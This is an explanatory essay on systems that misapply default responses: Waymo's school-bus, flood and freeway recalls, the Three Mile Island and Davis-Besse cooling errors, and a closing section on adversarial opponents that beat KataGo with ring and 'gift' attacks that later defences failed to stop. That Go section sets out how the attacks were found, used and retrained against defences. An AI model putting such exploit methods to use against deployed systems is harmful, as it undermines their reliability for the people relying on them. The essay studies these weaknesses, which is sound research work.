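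The public record from Austin suggests the opposite. The district had counted 19 incidents by 20 November, and press and NTSB reports date only about seven after that. NHTSA's majority must therefore include many incidents missing from the Austin count, perhaps from other cities or from Waymo's own data. NHTSA's summary lists eight Austin citations, and Bot Mutiny could not explain why the number is so much lower than the district's. NHTSA may have listed only those issued after the repair. The evidence establishes that the behaviour continued after 17 November, but not how often, or whether the cause was the old fault, wrong answers from assistants, failures to recognize the signals or something else.

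### More than 7,000 dark traffic lights

Three weeks before a Waymo car received a wrong answer to its question on 12 January, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across much of the city. California law tells drivers to treat a dark traffic light as a stop sign for every direction. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, 20 December 2025, so the software could handle them. But cars also sent remote staff so many requests for confirmation that a backlog formed, and cars stood in traffic waiting for answers.

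Head Topics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix as New Crash Involving Child Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) adds that people had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand and that one emergency vehicle was delayed by 40 minutes. These figures need confirmation because the same article misreports the question the car in Austin sent to its assistant.

An invented example shows how quickly a backlog can grow. Suppose 20 reviewers each need 30 seconds per request, so together they clear 40 requests a minute. On a normal day 10 requests arrive each minute, which keeps five reviewers busy and leaves 15 free. Then the power fails and 60 requests arrive each minute. With $\lambda$ for the requests that arrive per minute and $c$ for the number that the reviewers can clear, the backlog $Q$ after $t$ minutes and the wait $W$ of the newest request are

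$$Q(t) = (\lambda - c)\,t, \qquad W(t) = \frac{Q(t)}{c}.$$

The backlog grows by 20 requests a minute. After half an hour, 600 requests are waiting, and a car that has just sent one will wait 600/40 = 15 minutes. After an hour, the wait is 30 minutes. These delays build up even though no reviewer is slow and no request is unreasonable. At 39 requests a minute, the same team would just about keep up, with short delays when several requests arrive together. Above 40, the wait keeps growing for as long as the surge lasts. The backlog also remains after the surge ends. If arrivals drop to 30 a minute after half an hour, the backlog shrinks by only 10 requests a minute and takes another hour to clear.

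Cars usually request help for unrelated reasons, such as an odd delivery van or a fallen branch. In a power cut, hundreds of cars with the same software meet the same problem in the same hour, so their requests arrive together. A team sized for the average day is therefore too small when the cars depend on it most. Keeping up with the surge in the example would take 30 reviewers, 25 of whom would have nothing to do on a normal day.

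Reviewers could also answer faster, but people who hurry make more mistakes. At 20 seconds per request, the original 20 reviewers could clear 60 a minute and no backlog would form. If 1% of the answers to the 1,800 requests in that half hour were wrong, 18 cars would get bad advice, and each would have a log much like the one from East Oltorf Street.

Waymo could also have its cars request help less often. This seems reasonable at dark traffic lights, because a car that waits for an answer blocks everyone behind it. Without a good answer, the car should fall back on a simple rule and proceed carefully. The same service handled questions about school buses, but there a car should stay still if it has no answer or a doubtful one. It can do so safely because the wait ends when the bus leaves.

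The San Francisco failure was also easier to notice. Anyone on the street could see the stranded cars, and the problem was public within hours. A car that drives smoothly past a school bus after a wrong "No" attracts attention only if someone else is recording.

### Flooded roads and closed lanes

In May 2026 Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because of how their software responded to floods. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, describes how an empty car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit on 20 April. The car detected water that might be too deep to drive through "and proceeded at reduced speed". According to the filing, the cars might slow but not stop for such water on faster roads.

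Slowing down is the right response to a puddle and to many other hazards of unknown size. It is a poor response to deep water, because the car still enters the flood and can lose control. The software detected the danger here, as it had in the school-bus cases covered by the December recall, but responded in a way suited to a milder hazard, so a log entry that reads "water detected, speed reduced" would look like caution.

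Waymo first restricted where and when its cars could drive, using weather information and map changes, to make them less likely to encounter a flooded high-speed road. It was still developing a final remedy when it filed the recall. The restriction works even if the software still responds wrongly to deep water, but it does not change that response, so it doesn't help a car that meets an unexpected flood.

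Waymo issued two more recalls in November 2026, according to *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (The Straits Times, 2026). One concerned cars that could enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it. California had already barred Waymo from its freeways after cars drove into active construction zones, and Waymo then stopped freeway driving across the United States while it worked on a remedy. The other concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. A Waymo car had followed an officer's directions, and a collision occurred after something briefly blocked the officer from view. Waymo had finished updating the software for that problem by 6 November.

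### The overall safety record

By Waymo's own figures, the fleet involved in these cases crashes far less than human drivers do. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports the company's figures of 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer with injuries to pedestrians in the cities where it operates. NPR adds that independent analyses by the technology site Ars Technica and the newsletter *Understanding AI* support the claim that Waymo's cars are safer. Waymo's statements to the press express the 92% reduction as "twelve times fewer" pedestrian injury crashes, since the remaining 8% is about one twelfth.

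None of the reports on the school-bus incidents mentions an injured child. A Waymo car did hit a child near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, apparently with no school bus involved. She ran into the street from behind a double-parked car and suffered minor injuries. Waymo said its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her, and that according to its model, an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

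The best measure of how well the cars handle school buses is the share of encounters with stopped buses in which the car drives past. Crash statistics don't show this, because a car that illegally passes a bus without hitting anyone adds nothing to the crash count, and a good average can hide a weakness in a small group of cases. Mauricio Peña, Waymo's safety chief, has said the cars encounter school buses thousands of times a week. If that means 2,000, 20 weeks of school produce 40,000 encounters, and the 33 passes that the Austin and Atlanta districts had recorded by January come to about one in 1,200. The true rate was probably higher, because the passes were counted in only two districts and the encounters across the whole country.

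Human drivers are not good at this task either, as with the five other vehicles on East Oltorf Street. Peña claimed in KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school buses* (2025) that the November updates had made Waymo's cars better than human drivers around school buses. That may be true, but he gave no rate for either group. Waymo received 24 of the more than 7,000 citations in Austin, but a comparison with human drivers would also require Waymo's share of the traffic around school buses.

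Travis Pickford, an assistant chief of the district's police, instead compared Waymo with people who had been cited. About 98% of those who received a citation in the first semester did not receive a second, while Waymo kept receiving them. The comparison is somewhat unfair because Waymo's many cars together meet far more school buses than any one driver does. But it does reflect a difference in how people and Waymo's cars learn. A fine may persuade one person to drive more carefully the next morning. All of Waymo's affected cars ran the same software, so a citation for one of them changed nothing until engineers had found the cause, and a repair that missed the cause left the whole fleet with the same fault.

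## The Three Mile Island control room

People with the same training can share a fault, as the cars in Waymo's fleet did. In September 1977 and again in March 1979, crews at two American nuclear plants saw the same misleading gauge reading and responded by cutting back the reactor's emergency cooling. The first crew, at Davis-Besse in Ohio, realized what was wrong after about 20 minutes, and the event did no lasting harm. The second crew, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, took more than two hours, and about half of the reactor core melted. Little radioactivity escaped, but the accident is still the most serious at a commercial nuclear power plant in the United States.

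The policy in this case was partly written in the plant's manuals and partly remembered by the operators. They had learned it from the plant's owner and from Babcock & Wilcox, which built both reactors. President Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny to investigate the accident. The operators told the commission what they had believed at each stage, an account that a robotaxi's log can't provide.

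### Water, steam and a relief valve

In a reactor of this type, pumps push water, called the *coolant*, through the hot core and then through steam generators, where it heats a separate water system that drives the turbine. The coolant is far above 212°F and stays liquid only because it is under great pressure, normally about 2,155 pounds per square inch (psi). Shutting the reactor down stops the nuclear fission, but the radioactive material left in the fuel still produces heat, at first about 6% of the heat produced at full power. The core must stay covered with water for as long as the fuel produces this heat.

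The *pressurizer* is a tank connected to the coolant loop, with water at the bottom and a cushion of steam at the top that absorbs changes in pressure. If water fills the tank, the cushion is gone, and operators say the system has "gone solid". Pressure is then hard to control and may damage the pipes. A *relief valve* at the top of the pressurizer opens when the pressure gets too high. If it sticks open, operators can close the *block valve*, a second valve on the same line. If the loop loses water, *high-pressure injection* pumps start automatically and add about 1,000 gallons a minute.

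The control room had no instrument for the water level in the core. The *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* explains that operators judged it from the level in the pressurizer. This works as long as the rest of the loop contains only liquid. If water in the reactor starts to boil, the steam pushes water up into the pressurizer, so the gauge rises while the water level in the core falls.

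### How the crew came to cut the cooling

The reactor was running at 97% power when the pumps supplying the steam generators stopped, 36 seconds after 4 a.m. on 28 March. The coolant heated up and expanded, the pressure rose, and the relief valve opened as it should. Eight seconds after the pumps stopped, the reactor shut itself down. At 13 seconds, the pressure had fallen far enough for the relief valve to close, but the valve stuck open.

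A light on the control panel went out at about that moment. The light showed whether the valve's opening mechanism had electric power, so it would have gone out whether or not the valve had moved. The crew assumed that the valve had closed, so they didn't know that coolant was pouring out of it, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator. NRC accounts also describe the other instruments as inadequate or misleading.

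The pressure kept falling, and after two minutes the injection pumps came on. But the pressurizer level had been rising since the first minute. At first it rose for fairly ordinary reasons. The crew had started an extra pump, and the coolant was expanding again because the steam generators had boiled dry. About two and a half minutes after injection began, Edward Frederick, one of the two control room operators, shut down one injection pump and reduced the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. He later told the Kemeny Commission that the rapidly rising level had made him think injection was excessive and the system would soon go solid.

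The coolant began to boil about a minute later. Steam pushed more water into the pressurizer, the gauge rose further, and the crew thought this confirmed that the system was too full. They began to drain water through another line, the let-down line.

*Nuclear Plant Accidents*, by the Union of Concerned Scientists, a nuclear safety advocacy group, gives the flows after the cutback in injection. About 700 gallons a minute were leaving through the relief valve and more than 100 through the let-down line, while a single pump added 50, so the loop was losing at least 750 gallons a minute. The pumps could have replaced all of it if injection had stayed at 1,000 gallons a minute. The rate of loss must have dropped soon after the cutback, because total losses over the first 100 minutes were about 32,000 gallons, an average of 320 a minute. Those losses were still more than a third of all the coolant.

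### Correct steps for a different situation

A high pressurizer level was an ambiguous input. It could mean that the loop held too much water, in which case operators should reduce injection, or that steam was displacing water from the reactor, in which case they should inject as much as possible. The crew had encountered only the first situation, in the plant and in training, and their default response was to cut injection.

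If the loop had been overfull, almost everything the crew did would have been good practice. Reducing injection and draining water would have preserved the steam cushion. When an auxiliary building worker reported more than six feet of water in the sump under the reactor, Frederick recommended stopping the sump pumps, because nobody knew where the water came from and it might be radioactive. When the four main coolant pumps began to shake violently, soon after 5 a.m., the crew shut them down in two stages to protect the pumps and the pipes, as their training required. The pumps were shaking because they were moving steam along with water, and stopping them ended the forced flow through the core.

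The pressure gauge was the strongest evidence against the crew's belief that the system was overfull, because the pressure should then have been high and it was low. George Kunder, a technical superintendent who reached the control room at about 4.45, told the commission that he had never seen the pressurizer level so high with the pressure so low. He recognized that this was very unusual but did not know what was happening.

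Several other signs had an explanation that fitted the crew's belief, or no explanation at all.

| Time | Sign | The crew's interpretation | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.01 | Valve light is out | The relief valve has closed | The power to open the valve is off, but the valve is stuck |
| From 4.01 | Pressurizer level climbs | Too much water | Injection and expansion, later steam in the reactor |
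| First two hours | Pipe below the relief valve is hot | Residual heat and an old leak | Coolant is passing through the open valve |
| 4.11 | High-water alarm in the sump | Water of unknown origin | Coolant from the valve has overflowed its drain tank |
| 4.20 | Neutron count is high | None | Steam bubbles have displaced water in the core |
| After 5.00 | Coolant pumps vibrate | The pumps are at risk | The pumps are moving steam as well as water |

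The operators should have paid more attention to the pipe temperature. One emergency procedure gave 200°F as the sign of an open relief valve, and another told operators to close the block valve at 130°F. But a valve had been leaking slightly for some time, and William Zewe, the shift supervisor, remembered readings just under and just over 200°F on ordinary days. The plant had run above the 130°F limit for so long that operators no longer treated it as a reason to act. Zewe recalled a reading of about 230°F on the morning of the accident, though the recorded temperature reached 285°F. He thought the pipe was hot because the valve had opened briefly, as it was meant to.

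### A hundred alarms and a late printer

The crew also faced a crowded input. More than 100 alarms went off within minutes, and the panel had no way to suppress the minor ones. If 100 alarms sound over five minutes, an operator has three seconds for each. Craig Faust, the other control room operator, told the commission that he would have liked to throw away the alarm panel because it gave him no useful information.

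Engineers now call this an *alarm flood*, and a common industry guideline sets the threshold at ten alarms in ten minutes for one operator. Floods are hard to prevent just by making each alarm more accurate, because one event in a reactor upsets many measurements at once, just as the power cut in San Francisco caused hundreds of Waymo's cars to request help in the same hour. Most of the alarms at Three Mile Island were probably correct, but an alarm that an operator would notice on a quiet night, such as the one for water in the sump, was one of a hundred.

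A computer printed the alarms in order, which could have helped the crew reconstruct what had happened. But the printer was too slow and fell more than two and a half hours behind, longer than the relief valve was open. It also jammed at one point. Rising pressure in the relief valve's drain tank would have pointed to the valve, but the tank's gauges were on the back of the control panel, where the operators couldn't see them.

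A less important fault took up some of the crew's attention while the larger one continued. Emergency pumps had started, but two closed valves kept their water from reaching the steam generators. A yellow maintenance tag covered one of the two lights that showed the valves were closed, and nobody knows why the crew missed the other. Faust found the closed valves after eight minutes and opened them. The commission concluded that the delay had no significant effect on the outcome, but it added to the confusion.

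The crew closed the block valve at 6.22 a.m., two hours and 22 minutes after the relief valve had opened. It is uncertain who thought of closing it. In a telephone conference shortly after six, Leland Rogers, the manufacturer's representative at the plant, asked whether the block valve was shut, and he recalled hearing someone go to check and report that it was. Frederick testified that a supervisor arriving for the next shift had suggested closing it, and also that the operators closed it because they could think of nothing else to do. In the first two accounts, the prompt came from someone who had not spent the previous two hours acting on the belief that the system was full.

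Closing the valve stopped the leak, but the crew still misjudged the water level. They did not turn full injection back on for almost another hour, and then ran it for only 18 minutes. By 6.48 as much as two-thirds of the core may have been above the water.

### The same mistake at Davis-Besse

Mike Derivan was the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse on 24 September 1977, when a loss of feedwater to the steam generators raised the pressure and the relief valve opened and stuck. His crew, too, saw the pressurizer level climb and turned off high-pressure injection. Derivan (2014), in *TMI operators did what they were trained to do*, counts five licensed operators who took part in that decision or went along with it. Including the crew at Three Mile Island, about a dozen people at two plants made the same mistake, and none of them objected.

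After about 20 minutes Derivan realized that the valve was open. Even then, he writes, his crew were reluctant to restart injection, purely because of the gauge and their training. By that point they understood why the gauge was off its scale, and so why the rule didn't apply. The plant was running at about 9% power and its core was producing much less heat than the one at Three Mile Island would, which helps explain why nothing melted.

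The plant's report on the event did not identify turning off injection as a mistake, because its main author had been in the control room and thought it was right. The NRC's regional office objected to the omission. Derivan thinks the author was being honest, which is plausible. If so, the problem is worse, because an investigator who shares the operators' training will probably interpret their log as they would.

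### The engineers' memos

Kelly, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, did see the danger. On 1 November 1977 he wrote to colleagues that the Davis-Besse operators had stopped injection when the level recovered, without regard to the reactor's pressure. But he only asked for their thoughts and suggested guidelines. He didn't explain that boiling had driven the level up, and Derivan believes the memo lost most of its force as a result, because it read like a complaint about operators rather than new information about how the reactor behaved.

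A colleague named Walters answered nine days later, after talking to the training department. He wrote that the operators had responded correctly, considering their training, and he assumed that pressure and pressurizer level would move in the same direction during a leak. He also complained that leaving injection on would in effect pressure-test the whole system every time injection started. The manufacturer's specialists made the same mistaken assumption as the crew, even without alarms or time pressure.

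In February 1978 Bert Dunn, who ran the company's analysis of emergency cooling, sent a more forceful memo to the manager of licensing. He called the matter very serious and proposed a rule for when operators could stop high-pressure injection. They would have to meet one of two conditions:

1. The separate low-pressure injection system was delivering more water than the high-pressure pumps could, and had done so steadily for ten minutes.
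2. The pressure had returned to its normal operating value, and the coolant leaving the reactor was no hotter than normal.

Dunn's rule did not use the pressurizer level, so an operator could have followed it without knowing that the gauge might mislead, or why. At Three Mile Island the pressure was low and falling when Frederick reduced injection, so under the rule he should have left the pumps alone.

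The memo never reached him. The company's customer-facing staff worried that continued injection would make the system go solid, and in August 1978 they asked another department to settle the question. The company had sent the plants no new instruction by 28 March 1979. The fear that led operators to make the mistake also delayed the warning about it, even though the office staff had months to consider the question. Researchers in organizational learning study such lost warnings in their own right, but it is fairly clear that this one was lost because everyone who handled the memo checked it against the rule it was meant to correct.

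### Operator error, or faulty design and training

The NRC's *IE Bulletin 79-05A* (1979), issued eight days after the accident began, lists six "potential human, design and mechanical failures". The Kemeny Commission later named operator error, specifically the decision to turn off injection, as a fundamental cause, and listed the missed warning from Davis-Besse among the contributing factors. It also held the crew's training partly responsible for turning a minor event into a serious one.

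Derivan thinks this gets the order wrong. The manufacturer taught operators to control injection by the pressurizer level, and failed candidates who broke this rule in its certification exam. The rule was right for a leak in a part of the loop that contains water, but the manufacturer didn't understand how the plant would behave with a leak in the steam at the top of the pressurizer, which makes level and pressure move in opposite directions. He compares the operators to drivers who were taught to steer away from every skid, practiced on a simulator that rewarded the mistake, and then met ice for the first time.

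His case is very strong for the first decision. Individual carelessness is a poor explanation when two crews do the same thing 18 months apart and the manufacturer endorses it in writing between the two events. Better operators with the same training would probably have cut injection too. The psychologist James Reason later used the term *latent errors* for such faults, which exist in a system long before an operator triggers them.

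Derivan's explanation is weaker for the two hours that followed. He argues that all the crew's later errors came after the plant had entered a state they hadn't been prepared for. But his own crew entered the same state and got out of it after 20 minutes. He couldn't have inferred from the lower power at Davis-Besse that the valve was open. The Three Mile Island crew had a hot pipe, a flooded sump, low pressure and a written instruction to close the block valve, and any of these could have led them to the leak. Still, two cases are too few to show how often a typical crew would have recovered, and the operators weren't responsible for the alarms, the hidden gauges or the leaking valve that had made high temperatures normal.

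Derivan also suspects that the investigators understood the manufacturer's mistake but left it out to avoid affecting a lawsuit between the plant's owner and Babcock & Wilcox or raising the question of what else the industry had wrong. He offers no document or witness for this and calls part of it speculation. His claim that nobody understood how such leaks behave also needs correcting, because Carlyle Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, had worked out that the pressurizer level could mislead operators during a small leak, and Babcock & Wilcox received his analysis in 1978.

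### New procedures, simulators and control rooms

In April 1979 the NRC told plants with Babcock & Wilcox reactors not to rely on the pressurizer level alone, and to keep injection running until the coolant was safely below its boiling point. This was close to what Dunn had proposed 14 months earlier. Over the next few years the NRC also required changes to procedures, training and control rooms across the industry.

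The older emergency procedures were *event-based*. Operators first decided what had happened (a turbine failure, a broken steam pipe, a leak of coolant) and then opened the procedure for that event. A crew with the wrong diagnosis could follow every step correctly and still damage the reactor. In a *symptom-based* procedure, operators check a few measurements that show whether the core is safe, and they act on those even if they don't know the cause.

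One such measurement is the *subcooling margin*, the gap between the coolant's temperature $T$ and the temperature $T_{\text{sat}}$ at which water boils at the current pressure $p$:

$$\Delta T_{\text{sub}} = T_{\text{sat}}(p) - T$$

At 2,155 psi, water boils at about 647°F, so coolant at 580°F is 67 degrees below boiling. If a leak reduces the pressure to 1,350 psi, the boiling point falls to about 583°F and the margin shrinks to 3 degrees, although the coolant is no hotter than before. An operator who sees the margin vanish turns injection fully on and leaves it on until the margin returns, regardless of the pressurizer level. The operator doesn't have to work out first that a valve is stuck.

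The old rule also relied on a symptom, since it called for less injection when the level was high. It failed because the level didn't reliably show whether water covered the core. The subcooling margin is much more closely tied to the danger, because it reaches zero when the coolant starts to boil. The benefit of the new procedures therefore depends on the engineers having chosen the right measurements, as well as on the crew no longer having to diagnose the problem.

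Control rooms gained a display of the subcooling margin, a signal for the relief valve's actual position, and a single screen for the most important safety readings. Plants also had to review their panel layouts and put an engineer on each shift to advise the supervisor. For training, the NRC pushed owners towards simulators that copy their own control rooms. Before the accident, Babcock & Wilcox had not programmed its simulator to reproduce a combination of high level and low pressure like the one the crew faced. A closer copy of the control room wouldn't have fixed that by itself, because a simulator based on the same misunderstanding would still have let the crew practise the wrong response.

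The evidence that the changes worked is encouraging but indirect. American power reactors have run for more than 4,000 reactor-years since 1979 without another core melting. But equipment, maintenance and regulation changed over that time too, so the record doesn't show how much the procedures or the displays helped.

Davis-Besse provided a more specific test in June 1985, when it lost all feedwater to its steam generators and an operator's mistake made the situation worse. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2005) cites an NRC estimate that, without successful intervention, the water could have fallen below the top of the core in 37 minutes and exposed all of it in 41. The crew corrected the mistake, got several pieces of faulty equipment working and restored the feedwater in time. The plant's emergency procedure also required them to cool the core directly, by injecting water and letting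 it out through the relief valve. The shift supervisor held off because he expected the feedwater to return soon, which it did, and because he wanted to avoid an expensive clean-up.

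## Go programs that lose while expecting to win

Researchers trained a program to find situations that KataGo, a program that normally beats the best human players at the board game Go, misjudges. KataGo lost almost every game to this opponent, which a beginner can beat. In each lost game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and whoever controls more of the board wins. Adjacent stones of one colour form a group. The empty points next to a group are its *liberties*, and an opponent who fills the last one captures the whole group. A group that encloses two separate empty spaces, called *eyes*, is permanently safe, because the opponent can't fill both at once.

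### How KataGo chooses a move

KataGo uses a neural network with two outputs. The policy output gives a probability for each possible next move, and the value output estimates the chance of winning from a position. Before each move, KataGo searches through many possible continuations, using the policy output to guide which moves it tries and the value output to rate the positions they lead to. It usually plays the move it explored most. The search is measured in *visits*, each roughly one position examined. KataGo learned by playing against itself and adjusting the policy output to match the results of the search.

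The value estimate serves as the program's confidence during play. Search can correct it, but only in the positions it explores. If the policy and value networks both treat a threat as harmless, the search rarely visits the moves that would carry it out.

### An opponent trained against one program

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent by having it play against fixed copies of KataGo. The opponent learned only from its own moves, because learning from KataGo's would have taught it to imitate KataGo. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It started from random play and first played weak early versions of KataGo, then stronger ones that searched more.

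The first opponent won by a trick. It led KataGo, playing without search, to pass too early, which ended the game while the opponent was ahead under the scoring rules in use. The team added a rule against such passes, and this opponent then lost every game. They repeated the training against the patched program, using about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's own training had taken. The new opponent won by capturing a large group of KataGo's stones that formed a closed ring, which the team calls a *cyclic group*. It also beat KataGo without the patch:

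| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The opponent used 600 visits. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is stronger than any human with more than 128 visits, and at 10 million a single move takes more than an hour on a good home computer. More search helps, but it doesn't remove the weakness. The researchers took five games that KataGo had lost at 1 million visits and gave it a billion visits at the last position it could still have won, and it chose a losing move in all five.

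The opponent is not a strong player in general. One of the researchers, a Go novice, beat it twice, and it ranked among beginners on a public server.

### A game lost at move 189

*Game analysis*, a page on the project's website, describes a game in which KataGo played black with 1,600 visits per move. By move 9 it estimated its chance of winning at over 90%, which was fair because the opponent had opened badly. From move 20 the opponent built a small group in one corner area. The group looked dead, meaning that KataGo could expect to capture it eventually. KataGo's stones formed a ring around it. Starting at move 74, the opponent took more than 100 moves to surround the ring from outside.

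At move 189 KataGo could still have saved the ring with a simple move and won by a huge margin. According to the analysis, even someone who had played for only a few months might have found such a move. But KataGo played elsewhere, and after that nothing could save the ring. KataGo lost by 83.5 points.

A different game on the same page shows how the estimate can collapse. KataGo played white with 4,096 visits.

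| Move | KataGo's estimated chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 248 | 91% |
| 250 | under 1% |
| 254 | over 99% |
| 266 | under 1% |
| 268 | 99% |
| 272 | under 1% |
| 273 | The opponent captures the ring |

In some games, KataGo's search probably found the capture on some turns and missed it on others. More often, its estimated chance of winning stayed high and then dropped once, frequently just one move before the capture. In 25 lost games at 10 million visits, KataGo's last chance to win came an average of 8.4 moves before the capture. A rule to call in a human whenever confidence fell would therefore usually have triggered after the game was lost.

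KataGo's moves before the collapse look ordinary. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an online explainer of the research, describes them as small, slightly slack moves away from the ring, like those that AlphaGo, an earlier program, played when it was far ahead. They would be good enough if the ring were safe. An early, weaker version of KataGo held up better than later ones against an intermediate form of the attack. The team's Go expert suspects that this version made many unnecessary defensive moves when it was ahead, some of which happened to save the group, and that it saw the danger no better than later versions did.

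### A human uses the same pattern

That expert, a strong amateur named Kellin Pelrine, studied the opponent's games and then used the pattern himself, without a computer's help during play. *Human games* records that he won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program that was then the strongest on the Go server KGS. In another game he won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a top human player would normally beat anyone. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero, a separate program, at 100,000 visits.

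His wins show that the weakness doesn't depend on an exact sequence of moves or on one program. The trained opponent did much worse against programs it hadn't trained against, winning 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. In the discussion of *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, an experienced player suggests that it had memorized KataGo's habits. It left openings that KataGo would not take but that another program might take by accident, whereas human players tended to close them.

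### Why a ring might look safe

David Wu, who created KataGo, proposed a mechanism in a comment on the explainer. KataGo's network is convolutional, so in each layer a point on the board exchanges information mainly with its immediate neighbours. A simple way to count a group's liberties is for each stone to add its own to the total from one neighbour and pass the sum to the next. This gives the correct total at the end of a line of stones, but a ring has no end, so the network may count the same liberties again.

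Suppose that stone $i$ has $l_i$ liberties of its own and that totals move one stone clockwise per layer:

$$m_i(t+1) = l_i + m_{i-1}(t)$$

If all the totals start at zero, a ring of 20 stones with 3 liberties has a count of 3 after 20 layers and 6 after 40. A group with 3 liberties may be close to capture, while one with 6 often has time to spare. This is a toy version, and the real network would be much messier.

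There is good evidence that the ring itself contributes to the error. Wu found that KataGo's error often disappeared when he edited a position to break the ring but kept its other important features. Wang and colleagues broke the ring in one real position by changing the colour of a single stone. This didn't change any group's safety or the best next moves, yet many versions of KataGo evaluated the two boards very differently. The change strongly affected a few parts of the network's 26th layer, which extra training on ring positions also altered. Other Go programs misjudge these positions too.

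The double counting is still conjecture. Nobody in these studies traced a liberty count around a ring inside the network, and Wu put his confidence in the general explanation at just over 70%. A later experiment is evidence against the part about convolutions. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained a vision transformer, in which distant points can exchange information directly, to play Go. It reached roughly the level of top human players, but a retrained opponent still beat it with rings in 78% of games.

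This test does not rule out the other part of Wu's explanation, a lack of examples. He estimates that large, vulnerable rings occur naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games, so a method that fails on them barely hurts the network's performance in training. Tseng and colleagues also suspect self-play, because playing only against copies of itself gives a program little incentive to explore positions that all the copies misjudge.

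### Three defences and the attacks that beat them

In December 2022 Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from hand-picked ring positions, and the share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. The original opponent soon stopped winning. But Tseng and colleagues report that training the opponent further brought its win rate from 0% back up to 92%, using 8% of the computing power spent on the defence.

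They also tried a longer contest, training KataGo and the opponent against each other in turn for nine rounds. The final version of KataGo lost only a few percent of its games to the opponents from earlier rounds. The transformer was their third defence. The table shows how new or retrained opponents did against all three.

| Defence | Attack | Visits per move | Opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
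| Hand-picked positions, December 2023 version | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Same version | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| Same version | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-picked positions, May 2024 version | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, last opponent in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, separately trained opponent | 512 | 81% |
| Same version | Same opponent | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

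The defences made attacks harder. The separately trained opponent almost stopped winning when KataGo searched more, and Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to reproduce one of the new ring attacks by hand, according to *Positional adversarial training*. But the successful rings differed from the old ones in ways that hardly matter to a human, such as their size or the shape of the stones inside. KataGo had learned to handle particular rings without learning a rule that covered them all.

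In the "gift" attack, KataGo unnecessarily lets the opponent capture two stones and then needs to capture one back. A rule against repeating board positions forbids the recapture, so a group of the opponent's stones that should have died survives. In one published game, KataGo's estimated chance of winning had reached 98% by move 24, and the two damaging gifts came at moves 344 and 366. Wu explains in the discussion of *Beyond the Board* that similar shapes are fairly common in real games, where the repetition rule almost never matters and the gift is harmless. When he changed that rule in these positions, the network's predictions stayed the same. His best guess is that the network overgeneralizes from the harmless cases. If so, the gift is a default response that is right nearly every time.

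The newest version of KataGo in these tests dates from May 2024. Its developers retrain it continually, so the win rates may not hold for current versions.

### Searched-for errors and ordinary play

One objection is that these positions are contrived. A commenter on *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* called the ring weakness "a curiosity at best" and expected new training to remove it. The objection is partly right, because the opponent's win rate is not an error rate for ordinary games. The chance of losing a game through a ring is

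$$P(\text{ring}) \times P(\text{loss} \mid \text{ring}).$$

If Wu's estimate is right, the chance of a ring forming in ordinary play is below 0.1%. The trained opponent raises it to nearly 100%. Even in the ten losses that Pelrine examined, the opponent had built a ring or come within one stone of it. KataGo is probably also more likely to mishandle these rings, because the opponent learned to build the kinds it handles worst. The opponent's 97% win rate is therefore a poor guide to how KataGo would do with a ring that formed by accident.

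Ordinary play is a poor way to find the weakness because 100,000 games would contain fewer than 100 vulnerable rings. Even if KataGo lost every one of those games while estimating a 99% chance of winning, its overall win rate would fall by at most 0.1 percentage points, and a calibration check on all 100,000 games would hardly change. People had played and studied with KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before they did.

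Go programs also make related errors against opponents that were not trained to exploit them. Many misread *ladders*, long chains of forced moves that run diagonally across the board and that beginners learn early. Some have miscounted the liberties of very large groups or made mistakes in a complicated opening called the flying dagger. KataGo's developers addressed these problems one at a time with hand-written code or extra training positions. The transformer program had no such training for the flying dagger, and *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that the weakness seems to have appeared in its game against Ryan Li, a professional. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run*, a post about training KataGo on a human-composed problem, also lists large fights and unusual shapes among the weaknesses of Go programs. There is no comparable figure for how often errors on rare shapes decide games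 in ordinary play.

The prediction that new training would fix the weakness has held up poorly so far, since later opponents found both new ring attacks and the gift attack. The weakness still hardly matters to someone who uses KataGo to review club games, but it matters much more when an opponent gains from the program's mistakes, because their past rarity then offers little protection. After the ring attack became public, online players began finding new versions of it, and KataGo's training set grew to include them.

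## Language models on altered riddles and altered clinical cases

Researchers needed a specially trained opponent to find KataGo's weak positions. They can look for similar errors in a language model with less effort, by taking a problem with a well-known answer and changing one detail so that the answer is no longer correct. The idea goes back to an experiment on people.

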